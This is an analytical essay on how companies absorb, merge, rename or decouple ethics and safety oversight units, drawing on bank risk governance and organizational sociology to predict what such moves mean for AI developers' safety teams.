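# How firms absorb and decouple ethics and oversight functions, and what this predicts for AI safety teams

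## What it means to absorb or decouple an oversight function

Large firms often have oversight functions, units whose job is to check, advise on or restrain the work of other units. Banks have risk and compliance departments, manufacturers have safety engineers, and many technology companies have hired ethics or "responsible AI" teams. These units work alongside line management, the managers responsible for making and selling the product.

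AI companies have founded ethics and oversight units and then kept rearranging them. They dissolve a team, merge it into another, move it to another department or rename it, and they usually say that the work continues. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI placed its safety teams under a research executive (Stan, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, 2026). Google was moving a 90-person responsibility team from DeepMind, its AI laboratory, to global affairs, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, but nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for the work (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

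A firm that absorbs an oversight team can truthfully say that the work continues, since the same people may run the same tests under a new manager. The important questions are whether they can still delay a launch and whether anyone outside the company could tell if they lost that power. A firm might fold a safety team into product development because early advice does more good than a late objection, or because the late objections were a nuisance, and it is hard to tell from outside which reason applies.

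### The three lines model

Suppose a bank wants to offer a new home loan that requires only a tiny deposit. The lending division designs and sells the loan and earns the income from it, so the division's head is a line manager. A credit-risk department, which sells nothing, estimates how many borrowers would default if house prices fell, and caps how many of these loans the bank can hold. A compliance department checks the advertising against the law. A year later, internal auditors check a sample of loan files to see whether the lenders kept to the cap and, if not, whether the risk department noticed.

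A unit's reporting line is the chain of managers who set its tasks, budget, pay and promotions. If credit-risk analysts report to the head of lending, they may have to block a loan backed by the person who decides their bonuses. If they instead report to a chief risk officer who answers to the board of directors, the head of lending has to persuade them or appeal to someone more senior.

Auditors and bank supervisors call this division of duties the three lines model. The first line is the business units, which manage the risks they take. The second line is a separate function that checks the first, and the third line is internal audit, which checks both. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, includes the model in its guidance. Under its *Corporate governance* (2026), a bank's risk function should be independent of the business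 units and take no part in earning revenue, and internal auditors should not help run the functions they audit.

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's main body, takes a looser view of the second line. In its 2020 version of the model, the IIA wrote that first- and second-line roles "may be blended or separated" and that the lines describe roles rather than organizational units. It held that second-line staff are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting line, and that only internal audit is. The IIA released a revised model on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*. Mims notes in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (2026) that the revision keeps the core structure. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, the risk-management commentator Norman Marks prefers the new wording to the old but doubts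 that it distinguishes the second line from other functions. The second line now offers "expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge", and Marks objects that a great many departments do that. Information security, for example, both runs controls and advises on them.

AI companies run into the same difficulty. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) assigns the department that develops and operates an AI system to the first line, a risk management department to the second and internal audit to the third. Safety teams fit this scheme badly. According to Stan, the work of OpenAI's departing head of safety systems covered both methods for shaping how models behave and evaluations of their dangerous capabilities. The first is part of building the product, while the second is a check on the builders. A company that moves the people who do the shaping into its research division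 has arguably lost no check, but moving the evaluators there could weaken one. Readers can't tell from a headline about "the safety team" which group moved.

### Four moves

Absorption means moving an oversight function's people or tasks into the units it used to check, or into another department with different aims. Firms make four kinds of organizational change that either absorb the function or stop short of doing so.

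- **Dissolving a unit.** The bank closes its credit-risk department and asks each lending team to watch its own defaults. Every task may survive, but nobody is left to add up the exposures, and the Basel Committee expects a risk function to identify aggregate risks as well as individual ones. If the tasks lapse altogether, the firm has abolished the function, which goes further than absorbing it.
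- **Merging it into the line.** The credit-risk analysts stay together as a team, but their manager now reports to the head of lending. They gain earlier knowledge of new loans and a boss with sales targets.
- **Transferring it to another staff department.** The analysts move to legal or public affairs. They no longer depend on the lenders for their pay, but their new department has aims of its own, such as limiting lawsuits or protecting the bank's reputation, and they may see less of the product. Critics of Google's move feared a loss of both access and independence, according to Blueprint for Free Speech.
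- **Renaming it.** The department keeps its people, tasks and manager under a new title. This alone is not absorption. The Basel Committee treats an officer with another title as a chief risk officer so long as the post meets the same requirements for independence. A new name can still narrow what a team thinks its job is, and it makes the team harder to follow from one year to the next.

A single reorganization can combine several of these. The people involved may disagree about which one took place, as in the dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team.

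### Why absorption and decoupling differ

Decoupling is a lasting gap between a firm's formal structures or policies and what it does or achieves. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) describe two forms in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. In policy-practice decoupling, a policy or unit exists on paper but staff do not carry it out in daily work. In means-ends decoupling, staff carry out the policy in earnest, but it has little connection to the result it is meant to produce. Unlike absorption, which happens on a particular date, decoupling can continue for years without any change to the organization chart.

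Banking is the clearest example of a merged function that can still bind decisions. Under the Basel Committee's *Compliance functions* (2026), compliance staff may work inside a business unit and report to its managers, as long as they also report to the bank's head of compliance. The Committee argues that working closely with the business helps to catch problems early. In the home-loan example, a compliance officer who sits with the lenders hears about the tiny deposit while the loan is still being planned. If the lenders dismiss her concerns, she can take them to the head of compliance. Her power depends on that second reporting line, so a firm that placed compliance staff in its business units without one would get a quite different result.

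The evidence on separate units without power comes from technology companies. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers, at companies that had published principles and hired dedicated staff. Ali told Stanford HAI that some product teams still declined to work with the ethics team, which had no authority to insist on a review (*Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support*, 2023). Other teams asked for advice so close to launch that there was time for only a few of the fixes. When ethics staff asked for a delay, the manager in charge sometimes refused. In *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer report much the same from 26 people in similar jobs, who traced their difficulties to a lack of authority over the product. Both studies rely mainly on ethics workers' accounts, and a product manager might remember a refused delay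 as a reasonable judgement about a small risk, but the refusals still show that the manager made the final decision.

Some companies in Ali's study required product teams to complete an impact assessment early on, which the ethics team reviewed. If the product concerned something sensitive, such as bail or sentencing, and the review found a potential for unfair treatment, the ethics team joined its development from start to finish. Ali favours this arrangement but warned that it could become a box-ticking exercise. This arrangement suggests that a team's place in the release procedure may matter more than its place on the organisation chart. A merged team with a required step in that procedure could well be stronger than a separate team that has to ask to be involved.

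### Eight things to look for

The outcomes that matter after a reorganization are the oversight function's independence and its visibility. Independence is its ability to reach and act on a finding that line management dislikes. Visibility is how well people inside and outside the firm can see who does the oversight work, how much of it they do and what they find. Both have to be judged from indirect evidence.

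| | Sign that it is strong | Sign that it is weak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Independence** | | |
| Pay and budget | People outside line management set them | The managers under review set them |
| Power to delay a launch | The function can block or postpone a release | The function can only advise |
| Access to the board | Its head can meet directors without executives in the room | Findings reach directors only through line managers |
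| Protection from removal | The board must approve a dismissal, and the firm discloses it | A line manager can remove the head quietly |
| **Visibility** | | |
| Named unit and head | Outsiders can name both | The work has no single public owner |
| Identifiable staff | Outsiders can count or trace the people who do the work | Safety is a fraction of many people's jobs |
| Published findings | Reports carry the unit's name | Findings stay internal or lose their authorship |
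| Contact with outsiders | Staff talk to regulators and researchers | Only the press office does |

Bank supervisors have given the most thought to the independence half of the table. The Basel Committee's *Compliance and the compliance function in banks* (2005) lists four elements of independence: formal status, a head with overall responsibility, freedom from conflicts of interest, and access to information and staff. Access to information is as important as anything else in the table, because an analyst who cannot see the loan files cannot find problems in them. But outsiders can seldom check whether a function has this access, so it is a poor indicator.

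The Basel Committee warns that compliance staff may lose their independence if their pay depends on the results of the business line they oversee, but it generally accepts pay that depends on the whole bank's results. This distinction works well for a bank with dozens of business lines. It nearly disappears in a company that earns most of its money from one family of AI models, because pay that depends on the company's results then depends largely on the next launch.

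The Basel Committee advises banks to delay a new product until they have adequate risk management for it. It also discusses chief risk officers who sit on the committee that approves large loans. An officer who has voted for a loan is badly placed to criticize it later, so some banks prefer to let the officer veto loans but not vote for them. The same reasoning would apply to a safety team that helps design a model's safeguards and then has to judge whether they are good enough.

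A chief risk officer should also report directly to the board or its risk committee and be able to meet them without executive directors present. The board or that committee should review and approve the officer's pay and budget, and approve any dismissal. If the officer is removed, the bank should disclose it publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. This makes removal harder, because managers have to justify it to a supervisor with power over the bank.

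These standards are for banks, which have supervisors to enforce them, and they do not bind AI developers. They also describe formal arrangements, which a firm can decouple from practice. If nobody has ever used a veto, product teams might be fixing problems before it is needed, or its holder might not dare to use it. The most useful evidence is a record of a case in which the function found a problem, line management disagreed, and one of them prevailed.

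A function's visibility can change separately from its independence. A bank's risk department may be strong and yet almost unknown to the public, since its reports go to the board and, where required, to the supervisor. An ethics team can publish papers and speak at conferences while product managers ignore it. Public visibility matters more where no supervisor reads the internal reports, because it is the main way outsiders can notice that a function has weakened. Splitting up a unit makes its work less visible even when every task survives. Constantin pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly named the executive to whom its preparedness work reports until it disputed the news that the team was gone. The Basel Committee accepts that banks may spread compliance work over several departments, but asks them to make clear which department is responsible for what and to keep a single head of compliance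 over all of it.

### Kinds of evidence

Statistical studies of many firms can show whether a structure, such as a risk chief with real seniority, tends to go with better results, although firms that choose that structure may differ in other ways too. Interviews show how a launch decision unfolds from day to day, but only through people willing to talk. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get 25 interviews, and many who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Official inquiries into banks, NASA and Boeing could draw on internal documents and testimony that firms do not normally publish, but such inquiries begin after something has gone wrong, so they leave out organizations that had the same arrangement and no disaster. The evidence on particular AI developers' safety teams is mostly press reports, company statements and public accounts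 from people who left. These sources give good detail about names, dates and reporting lines, but much less about budgets, pay and launches that somebody tried to stop.

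## Decoupling theory and why firms keep structures that do not govern their work

An ethics team can be worth its cost to a company even if nobody acts on the team's advice, because outsiders trust, fund and insure organizations that have the expected departments. Sociologists worked out this explanation in the 1970s, largely from studying schools.

### Meyer and Rowan's argument

Researchers who watched organizations closely kept finding that staff broke the rules, decisions were not carried out, and inspections were too vague to control anything. These findings conflicted with theorists' long-held assumption that organizations have departments, job titles and written rules because these help to coordinate complicated work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, tried to explain why formal structures spread even when they do little to govern the work.

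Meyer and Rowan argue that laws, courts, professions and public opinion treat certain structures as signs of a well-run organization. They call the beliefs behind these structures myths, meaning that people take them for granted without checking whether the structures work, though the beliefs can be true. For example, once society regards workplace safety as a job for specialists, a firm without a safety department looks negligent. Another of their examples is No Smoking signs, which protect a firm from charges of negligence whether or not anyone enforces them. Economists' forecasts reassure investors even if nobody reads them, and after a plan fails, managers can point to the forecasts to show that they were prudent.

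These structures often conflict with efficient work. A general rule fits some cases badly, and a safety inspector may hold up an urgent delivery for no good reason. A university that hires a Nobel laureate for prestige may attract grants and better students, but it gets less teaching for its money. Outside audiences also want incompatible things, so an organization that tries to please them all ends up with several departments claiming authority over the same decision.

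Meyer and Rowan consider four ways an organization could handle a structure that conflicts with its work, and find fault with each. It could refuse to adopt the structure and present itself as efficient, but it would lose outside support and might struggle to prove its efficiency. It could follow the rules rigidly and shut itself off from outsiders, but they would soon notice it was failing at practical tasks. It could admit that the structure had little to do with the work, but the structure would then lose its value. It could also promise reform, but this would concede that the present structure is defective.

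Organizations tend to decouple instead: they keep the structure and let the work go on separately. Managers delegate tasks to professionals and do not watch them closely. They set vague goals, avoid collecting figures on results and leave staff to settle problems informally. Because a serious inspection would expose the gap between the structure and the work, they keep inspections rare or ceremonial. Outsiders often cooperate, since an accrediting agency finds it easier to accept an organization's credentials than to investigate the work behind them.

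American school districts, for example, had to employ certified teachers, place pupils in recognized grades and teach recognized subjects, and outsiders paid close attention to whether they did. Outsiders paid much less attention to what happened during lessons or how much pupils learned. In Meyer and Rowan's phrase, schools "produce students, not learning". A district that measured learning carefully might discover that some of its certified teachers taught very little, which would damage its reputation. Districts could safely avoid measuring it because attendance was compulsory and each had a near-monopoly.

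Meyer and Rowan thought that organizations vary in how much they behave like this. At one end of the range, producers whose output buyers can easily judge have to monitor their work closely. At the other end are organizations that survive because people have confidence in them. Car makers are nearer the first end than schools, since a customer or a government can inspect a car and show that it is defective, which is harder to do with a high-school graduate.

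An AI company is arguably at both ends. Its customers can tell within days whether a new model writes better code, and can switch to a competitor if it doesn't, but they cannot tell whether its safety team has made a rare disaster less likely. The theory therefore suggests that the same firm will manage its product closely and its safety work loosely. This need not be permanent because, as Meyer and Rowan stress, societies can change what they are able to evaluate. Crash-test ratings, for example, gave car buyers a way to compare safety.

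Decoupling does not require anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan argue that decoupled organizations run on good faith: people assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly, and many work hard behind the scenes to make that true. *Faking it or muddling through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews at 17 multinational corporations and finds that firms under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Some managers did it deliberately, when they knew more about the firm's conduct than the outsiders pressing them. In other firms, outsiders wanted conflicting things, managers disagreed about how to respond, and a gap opened between policy and practice without anybody planning it. The fact that a company ignores its safety team is therefore poor evidence of what its executives intended.

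### Loose coupling can protect a team

Meyer and Rowan drew on an idea that the psychologist Karl Weick had developed in *Educational Organizations as Loosely Coupled Systems* (1976). Two parts of an organization are loosely coupled if they respond to each other but each keeps its own identity. In Weick's example, a school's counselling office and its principal's office deal with each other, but the link may be weak, infrequent or slow. He thought loose coupling had advantages as well as costs. A failure in one part need not spread to the rest, and each part can adapt to its own circumstances.

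An oversight function needs some loose coupling, because independence is a form of it. A credit-risk department is too tightly coupled to the lenders if its estimates change whenever the head of lending complains, and too loosely coupled if its estimates have no effect on which loans the bank makes. In a good arrangement, the findings strongly influence the business, but the business has little influence on the findings. Moving a safety team into a product division increases influence in both directions, and it is hard to know in advance which effect will be larger.

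### Why firms copy each other's structures

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organizations in the same field become so similar, and identified three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from governments and from other organizations that a firm depends on. Mimetic pressure arises when managers are unsure what works and copy a firm that seems successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members learn similar things in training and take them from one employer to the next.

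An AI developer might set up an evaluation team because a government customer demands one, a rival already has one, or the researchers it wants to hire expect one. If five developers have such teams, this is weaker evidence for the design than it seems, because four may have copied the fifth. The teams may also do different work. Meyer and Rowan expected organizations in the same industry to have similar structures but quite varied practices.

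Firms can also influence the standard by which others judge them, as the legal sociologist Lauren Edelman showed in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), which used a survey of 346 American organizations. The civil rights laws of the 1960s forbade employers to discriminate but did not make clear how to comply, and enforcement was weak. Employers responded with equal-opportunity offices, written rules and grievance procedures, which were visible signs of effort that managers could introduce without giving up much control over hiring and promotion. As these structures spread, they came to define compliance. In later work, Edelman and her coauthors found that federal judges increasingly treated the existence of such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking how well they worked.

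A law that required AI developers to manage risks "reasonably" would leave them in much the same position as those employers. The firms that published the first risk frameworks and appointed the first safety committees would help define the word. There is a respectable case for this, since legislators cannot specify tests for models that do not exist yet and developers know the technology best. The danger is that a court or regulator will check only whether a firm has a safety committee.

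Edelman thought these offices were more than symbolic and could become a base for people who wanted real change. Later studies of recoupling developed this idea.

### From unused policies to ineffective ones

In the 1970s, organizations could often adopt a policy without anyone checking whether they followed it. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a review of research on decoupling, Bromley and Powell (2012) argue that demands for accountability and transparency now push organizations to do what their policies promise. According to Ali and colleagues, who apply the review to technology companies, the public is likely to see an unused policy as a moral failure, so the policy no longer earns the firm any legitimacy. This gives firms an obvious reason to implement their policies.

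In means-ends decoupling, a firm carries out a policy without achieving its purpose. Outsiders can check whether a policy was carried out much more easily than whether it worked. Bromley and Powell conclude that this form of decoupling has become the more common and more consequential one.

A hypothetical AI company has an evaluation team of ten people. The company promises in its published policy that the team will test every new model for the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and that no model will go on sale until the team has reported on it.

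The tests take three weeks. In March the product division finishes a model and schedules the launch for nine days later, because a competitor has just released one. The team tests an unfinished version instead and doesn't test the final one until customers are already using it. The same thing happens in June. Meanwhile the policy stays on the company's website, and the head of the team describes it at conferences. This is policy-practice decoupling, and an outsider could prove it by comparing the launch date with the date of the report on the final version.

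Then a newspaper obtains the dates, and the company reforms by giving the team its three weeks every time. The team asks each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, and the company may sell any model that scores below 80%. The next model scores 71%, so the company sells it. But suppose that people who try to build a weapon mostly get stuck on laboratory technique, which the questions do not cover. A model that scores 71% could then be a better laboratory tutor than one that scores 85%. Everybody has followed the policy, but the score is a poor measure of the danger. This is means-ends decoupling, and nobody could detect it from the dates. Somebody would have to test whether novices get further in a laboratory with the model's help than without it, which is slow and expensive.

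Ali and colleagues, summarising Bromley and Powell, give three conditions that favour means-ends decoupling, and the invented company meets all of them. First, the outcome is hard to measure, since everyone would expect a year without a biological attack with or without the team. Second, people inside the firm champion an outside cause. The evaluators joined because they worry about biological weapons, and they make sure that the tests take place. Third, the company faces conflicting outside demands. A regulator wants documented tests, customers want the model soon, and academic biologists disagree about which abilities matter. A fixed set of questions partly satisfies each group, even if none of them would have designed it that way. Ali and colleagues judge AI ethics as a whole to be a good candidate for this kind of decoupling.

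Bromley and Powell expect that when organizations try to monitor work whose effects are unclear, their internal structures become more complicated, reform never ends, and resources drift away from the main goal. The invented company might add a chemistry test, a dashboard and a committee to review the 80% threshold. Since nobody can show that these additions reduce the danger, every new executive has grounds to redesign them. The biologists who could have run the laboratory study spend their time writing more questions. If Bromley and Powell are right, frequent reorganization of a safety team may reflect uncertainty about what works rather than an attempt to weaken the team.

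There is some evidence that scrutiny brings practice into line with policy, but it does so only partly. Brandtner (2021) compared nonprofits' survey answers about their management with about five million words from their websites. Professional staff and regular evaluation kept organizations from embellishing, but mismatches between talk and practice remained frequent, and organizations that outsiders rated sometimes played down management practices they really had. Policy-practice decoupling evidently persists, at least among nonprofits. AI developers have more money at stake in a launch and usually keep more secrets, so there is little reason to think scrutiny works better on them.

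Means-ends decoupling also creates a problem for researchers. In a study that counts policies, staff and completed reviews, the invented company would get a perfect score after its reform. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024), a study of corporate social responsibility, urges researchers to examine how such activities affect the environment and society, not only whether companies carry them out. This is hard to do for AI safety work, because its effects are mostly accidents that did not happen.

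### When symbolic structures start to bind

Meyer and Rowan described loose coupling as a stable solution, but several later studies found that it can break down because people inside the organization change what the organization does.

In *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), the sociologist Tim Hallett reported on his two years of observation at an American elementary school. Its teachers were used to running their classrooms as they saw fit, whatever the official policy. Then a new principal took accountability seriously and began to check what they did. The policy now governed daily work, a change known as recoupling. In the turmoil that followed, teachers no longer knew what their job required, and they organized against the principal. Carrigan (2020), in *Inhabited institutionalism*, places the study in a line of research that treats institutions as populated by people, whose interactions shape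 how a policy works in a given place.

András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) describes a quieter way for a procedure that exists only on paper to take effect. It studies a government agency in a post-Communist country that had formally adopted a new budgeting procedure, while its officials went on allocating money by their own judgement. To keep up appearances, the agency hired staff with the training to produce the right documents. These recruits believed in the procedure, and as their numbers grew and some of them rose to senior posts, they began to use it for real decisions.

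The same could happen to an AI company's ethics team. If the company wants the team to impress outsiders, it has to hire people whom outsiders respect, and most of those people care about the work. They are also the most likely to object when product managers ignore it. Ahlawat and colleagues argue that decoupling leaves nobody formally accountable for turning principles into results, but that this can give individual employees room to reshape the firm. However, *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) describes practitioners who had reached an ethical judgement but lacked the institutional conditions to act on it.

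People can even cause recoupling by accident. *Make Way for the Algorithms* (Pachidi, Berends and colleagues, 2021) describes a sales organization whose staff disliked a new algorithmic technology and pretended to go along with it. According to the study, their pretence helped bring about the technology's full introduction because it concealed a deeper struggle over what was worth knowing and who had the authority to decide.

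Recoupling can also be temporary. Duncan examined how school principals carried out state-required teacher evaluations. To spare teachers stress, many principals let them stage a lesson for the formal observation that followed district policy but differed from their usual lessons. Practice matched policy only during the observation. Similarly, an AI company might follow its evaluation policy scrupulously for the one model that an outside auditor examines each year.

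Tilcsik's account depends on committed staff staying long enough to become numerous and senior. A reorganization that scatters them could stop this process by leaving each one alone among colleagues with other priorities. It could also speed the process up if they win over their new teams or rise to run them. Neither Hallett nor Tilcsik studied a firm that dispersed such staff, so their work doesn't show which is more likely. It would help to know where a safety team's former members end up and how senior they are.

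### A test for a merely symbolic ethics office

Published principles give outsiders little evidence of whether an office is symbolic. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) points out that principles become ethics washing, the false advertisement of ethical conduct, only when a firm fails to turn them into regular practice.

One proposed test looks at power. It relies on a theory that David Hickson, Robert Hinings and colleagues published in 1971, *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*. In their account, a unit has power to the extent that it meets three conditions:

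- It copes with uncertainty on behalf of other units. A legal department does this when it works out how a court is likely to rule.
- The organization cannot easily replace it, for example because nobody else has the expertise.
- It is central, meaning that its work connects with the work of many other units and that the organization's main business would quickly suffer if it stopped.

Scholars of ethics washing have applied this to AI companies. In their version, an ethics office is more than symbolic if and only if it has at least some power in this sense. They suggest that a journalist or auditor could ask whether some projects need the office's approval, whether it has ever refused, whether other units obey its decisions, and what would go wrong if it closed.

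Their main example is the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which Google announced in March 2019 to advise on its AI principles. Its unpaid outside members were to meet four times a year, and Google's engineers were free to ignore the council's recommendations. Google dissolved it after nine days, following protests over its membership. Google's research and products continued as before, so the council fails the test easily.

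The condition of centrality suits units that keep a business running, such as purchasing or payroll, but not units that restrain it. If a bank closed its credit-risk department, lending would speed up, and the losses might not appear for years. The department would therefore fail the test, even if it had been refusing bad loans every week. A firm can make a safety team central by requiring the team to sign off on each launch. But if the managers who want to launch can also remove that requirement, the team is central only for as long as they allow it. A law requiring the sign-off would give the team much firmer power. The test's proponents recognize this when they list pressure from governments, customers and powerful insiders as the likely sources of an ethics office's influence.

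The test is also too strict in one respect. An office without formal power might still persuade a few engineers to fix a real flaw. The test's proponents concede this but would still call the office "merely performative", which seems wrong if it got a flaw fixed. It would be clearer to say that the office has influence but cannot count on it.

Power does not guarantee good results either. An office could be indispensable because it is skilled at keeping embarrassing research out of the newspapers. The proponents treat offices like this, which powerful people have co-opted, as a further kind of ethics washing, along with offices that have too few staff or apply their principles only when convenient. But they also argue that an ethics office with power must be promoting ethical conduct to some degree. This does not follow, because power means only that other units have to take account of the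 office, whatever its aims.

After the reform, no model goes on sale without a report from the hypothetical evaluation team. The team reduces uncertainty for the company's lawyers, nobody else has its expertise, and a launch has to wait for it. It passes every part of the test, even though it doesn't ask about the main danger. So the test can detect policy-practice decoupling but not means-ends decoupling, which Bromley and Powell consider the more common form.

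It is also hard in practice to tell from a company's answers whether its ethics office is decoupled. The proponents argue that a company that advertises its ethics office ought to answer detailed questions about it, and that failure to do so is a reason to suspect ethics washing. They add that silence is not conclusive, and they are right, because lawyers often advise it for other reasons. Good answers are not conclusive either, since a polished account of an ethics office could be one of the elaborate displays of confidence that Meyer and Rowan predicted from organizations with decoupled structures.

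Records of disputes with line management are harder to fake, and they can also help detect means-ends decoupling. If a company changed a product because of an office's finding, the office had power on that occasion. If later measurements show that the change made the product safer, the office's work also served its purpose.

### What would count against the theory

If a firm ignores its safety team, a decoupling theorist can call the team symbolic, and if the firm starts to obey it, the theorist can call this recoupling. The theory fits both outcomes equally well, so it explains neither. *Uninhibited Institutionalisms*, by Alvesson, Hallett and Spicer, complains that institutional theory, the wider school to which decoupling belongs, now covers so much that it is hard to say what is distinctive about it. The paper also finds two different accounts of conformity in the theory. In one, shrewd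 managers adopt a structure for show and protect the real work from it. In the other, people follow a social script because they cannot imagine doing anything else. The paper points out that people who follow scripts without thinking would be bad at building a false front. Shrewd managers would copy a rival's safety team in name only, while managers following a script would copy its working methods too.

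The objection is fair to loose uses of the theory, but Meyer and Rowan did make claims that could turn out to be false. Findings like these would count against them:

- Firms set up oversight functions just as often when no regulator, customer or profession expects them to.
- Firms with the expected structures do no better at raising money, avoiding liability or surviving than similar firms without them. Meyer and Rowan suggested an experiment in which banks consider loans to firms that differ only in their formal structures.
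- The gap between policy and practice is just as wide where outsiders can easily measure results as where they cannot.
- Firms that adopted a function under outside pressure readily let outsiders test what it achieves, and publish the results when they are bad.

Researchers can test Tilcsik's explanation of recoupling if they record how many committed staff a function has, and how senior they are, before finding out whether its findings changed any decisions. The explanation would fail if functions with few committed staff came to bind decisions as often as functions with many.

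A weak safety team is not enough to confirm decoupling theory, because a sensible manager might overrule a team that is new or gives poor advice. If that were the reason, managers would want to know how well the team performs, and would expand or cut it accordingly. Meyer and Rowan predict that managers would avoid finding out. An outsider with access to internal documents could check whether anyone had ever compared the team's warnings with what happened after launch.

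If a firm keeps a structure because it satisfies outsiders, the firm should be reluctant to close it while they are paying attention and more willing once they have lost interest. Decoupling theory would not easily explain a company that dissolved an admired safety team at the height of public concern and gained nothing from doing so that outsiders valued. Nor would it easily explain a company that regularly delayed launches on the advice of a safety team it had never told outsiders about.

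## Other theories of repeated reorganization and what each predicts

Decoupling theory explains well why a firm might keep a weak safety team for years. It explains less well why a firm would keep moving the team, because a structure meant to reassure outsiders should work best if it stays where they can find it. Several other theories address repeated reorganization directly, and most do not assume that anyone wants the team to be weak.

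Large firms also reorganize often for reasons unrelated to oversight. Raveendran notes in *Seeds of change* (2020) that LG Electronics reorganized nine times between 2002 and 2012, and Nokia eight times. Raveendran tracked 34 mobile phone makers from 1983 to 2008 and counted 102 changes to their top-level units, or about one per firm every four years. A new chief executive, a merger or a rival's example can set off a reorganization, and a safety team may move only because the units around it are moving. Frequent moves point to a cause specific to safety only if comparable departments, such as legal or information security, move less often.

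### Specialists need both distance and contact

Lawrence and Lorsch's *Organization and environment* (1967) compared companies in the American chemical, food and packaging industries. It helped to found the contingency school. According to Talking About Organizations, a podcast by management scholars, this school holds that there is no one best way to organize because the right structure depends on a firm's circumstances.

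Lawrence and Lorsch used "differentiation" for how far departments differ in their goals, time horizons and habits of work, and "integration" for how well departments cooperate when their work has to fit together. A research chemist may plan years ahead and care most about getting an answer right, while a sales manager needs something to sell this quarter. These differences help each of them do their job well but make it harder for them to agree on a product. The most successful chemical companies had departments that differed sharply and still cooperated well. They employed people whose whole job was to link the departments, and their managers argued disagreements out instead of smoothing them over. Packaging companies, whose products changed slowly, could manage with more similar departments and simpler links.

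In an AI company, merging evaluators with developers makes the evaluators' view less distinct, and separating them delays the evaluators' advice, so each arrangement gives managers a real reason to try the other.

Lawrence and Lorsch's findings support adding links between departments while keeping them distinct. The Basel Committee similarly lets compliance staff sit with the business as long as they also report to a head of compliance. By this reasoning, a company that merges its evaluators into a development team should worry if the evaluators stop disagreeing with the developers. But Lawrence and Lorsch studied only ten companies and judged their success in commercial terms, so their findings bear only indirectly on safety.

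### The case for putting safety staff inside development teams

Executives who merge a safety team into development usually say that it will have more effect there, and they have a good argument. Some decisions, such as what data to train a model on, are hard to reverse by the time a separate team sees the finished product. People who work on a model every day know where it is weak. Engineers are also more likely to listen to a colleague who has helped them than to a stranger who arrives a week before the launch. The ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed complained that product teams consulted them too late to change much.

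Employees of Salesforce and Sony described such arrangements in interviews that VentureBeat published in 2021. Salesforce had just moved its Office of Ethical and Humane Use from its Office of Equality into its product organization. Kathy Baxter, who led ethics work there, described sitting down with engineers and product managers to ask where their training data would come from and whether a product should exist at all. At Sony, Alice Xiang said that ethics reviews began "before people have written a single line of code". Sony also kept an ethics office at corporate headquarters, and business units had to give that office information about the AI products they were building.

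These accounts come from people who were running the arrangements, and Sony's arrangement was less than a year old, so they show what the designers hoped for. An outsider would want to know how early the ethics staff heard about products before and after the change, and how many products they altered in each period. Managers who believe in integration have good reason to collect those figures, since they would prove the managers right.

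The case for early advice is strong for preventing flaws, where early knowledge matters most. It is much weaker for deciding whether a finished model is safe enough to sell, for the same reason that some banks do not let risk officers vote for loans. A company that fully accepted the argument could still keep a few people outside the development team to make that final judgement. If it moves everyone into the team and also drops the required safety review before launch, the argument does not explain why it dropped the review.

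Critics of in-house ethics work still see some role for integration. Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru jointly led Google's ethical AI team, and both lost their jobs there. Mitchell told VentureBeat that the choice between independence and integration was one of the field's fundamental tensions. Gebru leaned towards independence but wanted both independent and integrated staff. She conceded that a company can point to its independent researchers as proof that it cares while ignoring what they find.

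### Swinging between two structures

*Being Efficiently Fickle* (Nickerson and Zenger, 2002) argues that a firm can gain by switching back and forth between two structures even if nothing in its market has changed. The paper assumes that a firm must either centralize a decision or decentralize it. Each structure, left in place for long enough, produces its own kind of behaviour, and neither produces anything in between. But habits, friendships and unwritten rules change more slowly than the organization chart, so for some time after a switch the firm combines the new structure with the old habits.

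Nickerson and Zenger were writing about firms in general, but a safety team makes a good illustration:

1. A company has a separate safety team. Its evaluators have high standards and are used to saying no, but they hear about new models late.
2. The company merges them into the development teams. The chart changes in a day, while the evaluators keep their old standards and still compare notes with each other. They now see models early as well, so for some months the company gets the benefits of both arrangements.
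3. The old habits fade. The evaluators take on their new colleagues' deadlines, and recruits arrive who never worked in the separate team.
4. Managers notice problems that the old team would have caught, and they set up a separate team again. Its members still have friends in development who tell them things early. Over time they lose touch, and the company is back at the first stage.

An invented example shows why the timing matters. Evaluators' habits are scored from 0, for people who think entirely like developers, to 100, for people who keep entirely to themselves, and the company does best at around 50. Each year the score moves a fifth of the way towards 0 if the team is merged with the developers, or towards 100 if it is separate. If the company merges the team when the score is 60, the score falls to 48 after one year and 38 after two. If it then separates the team, the score rises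 to 51 and then 61. Reorganizing every two years therefore keeps the score near the middle, whereas ten years in the merged structure would lower it to 6.

Slow habits are an advantage in this scheme. If habits moved half the distance each year, the score would drop from 60 to 30 in the first year, and the company would have to pay for reorganizations much more often to stay near 50. Nickerson and Zenger therefore find benefits in inertia, which other theorists had described as a threat to a firm's survival. Zenger, Lazzarini and Poppo had already suggested in *Informal and formal organization in new institutional economics* (2000) that managers can use such swings to steer informal habits.

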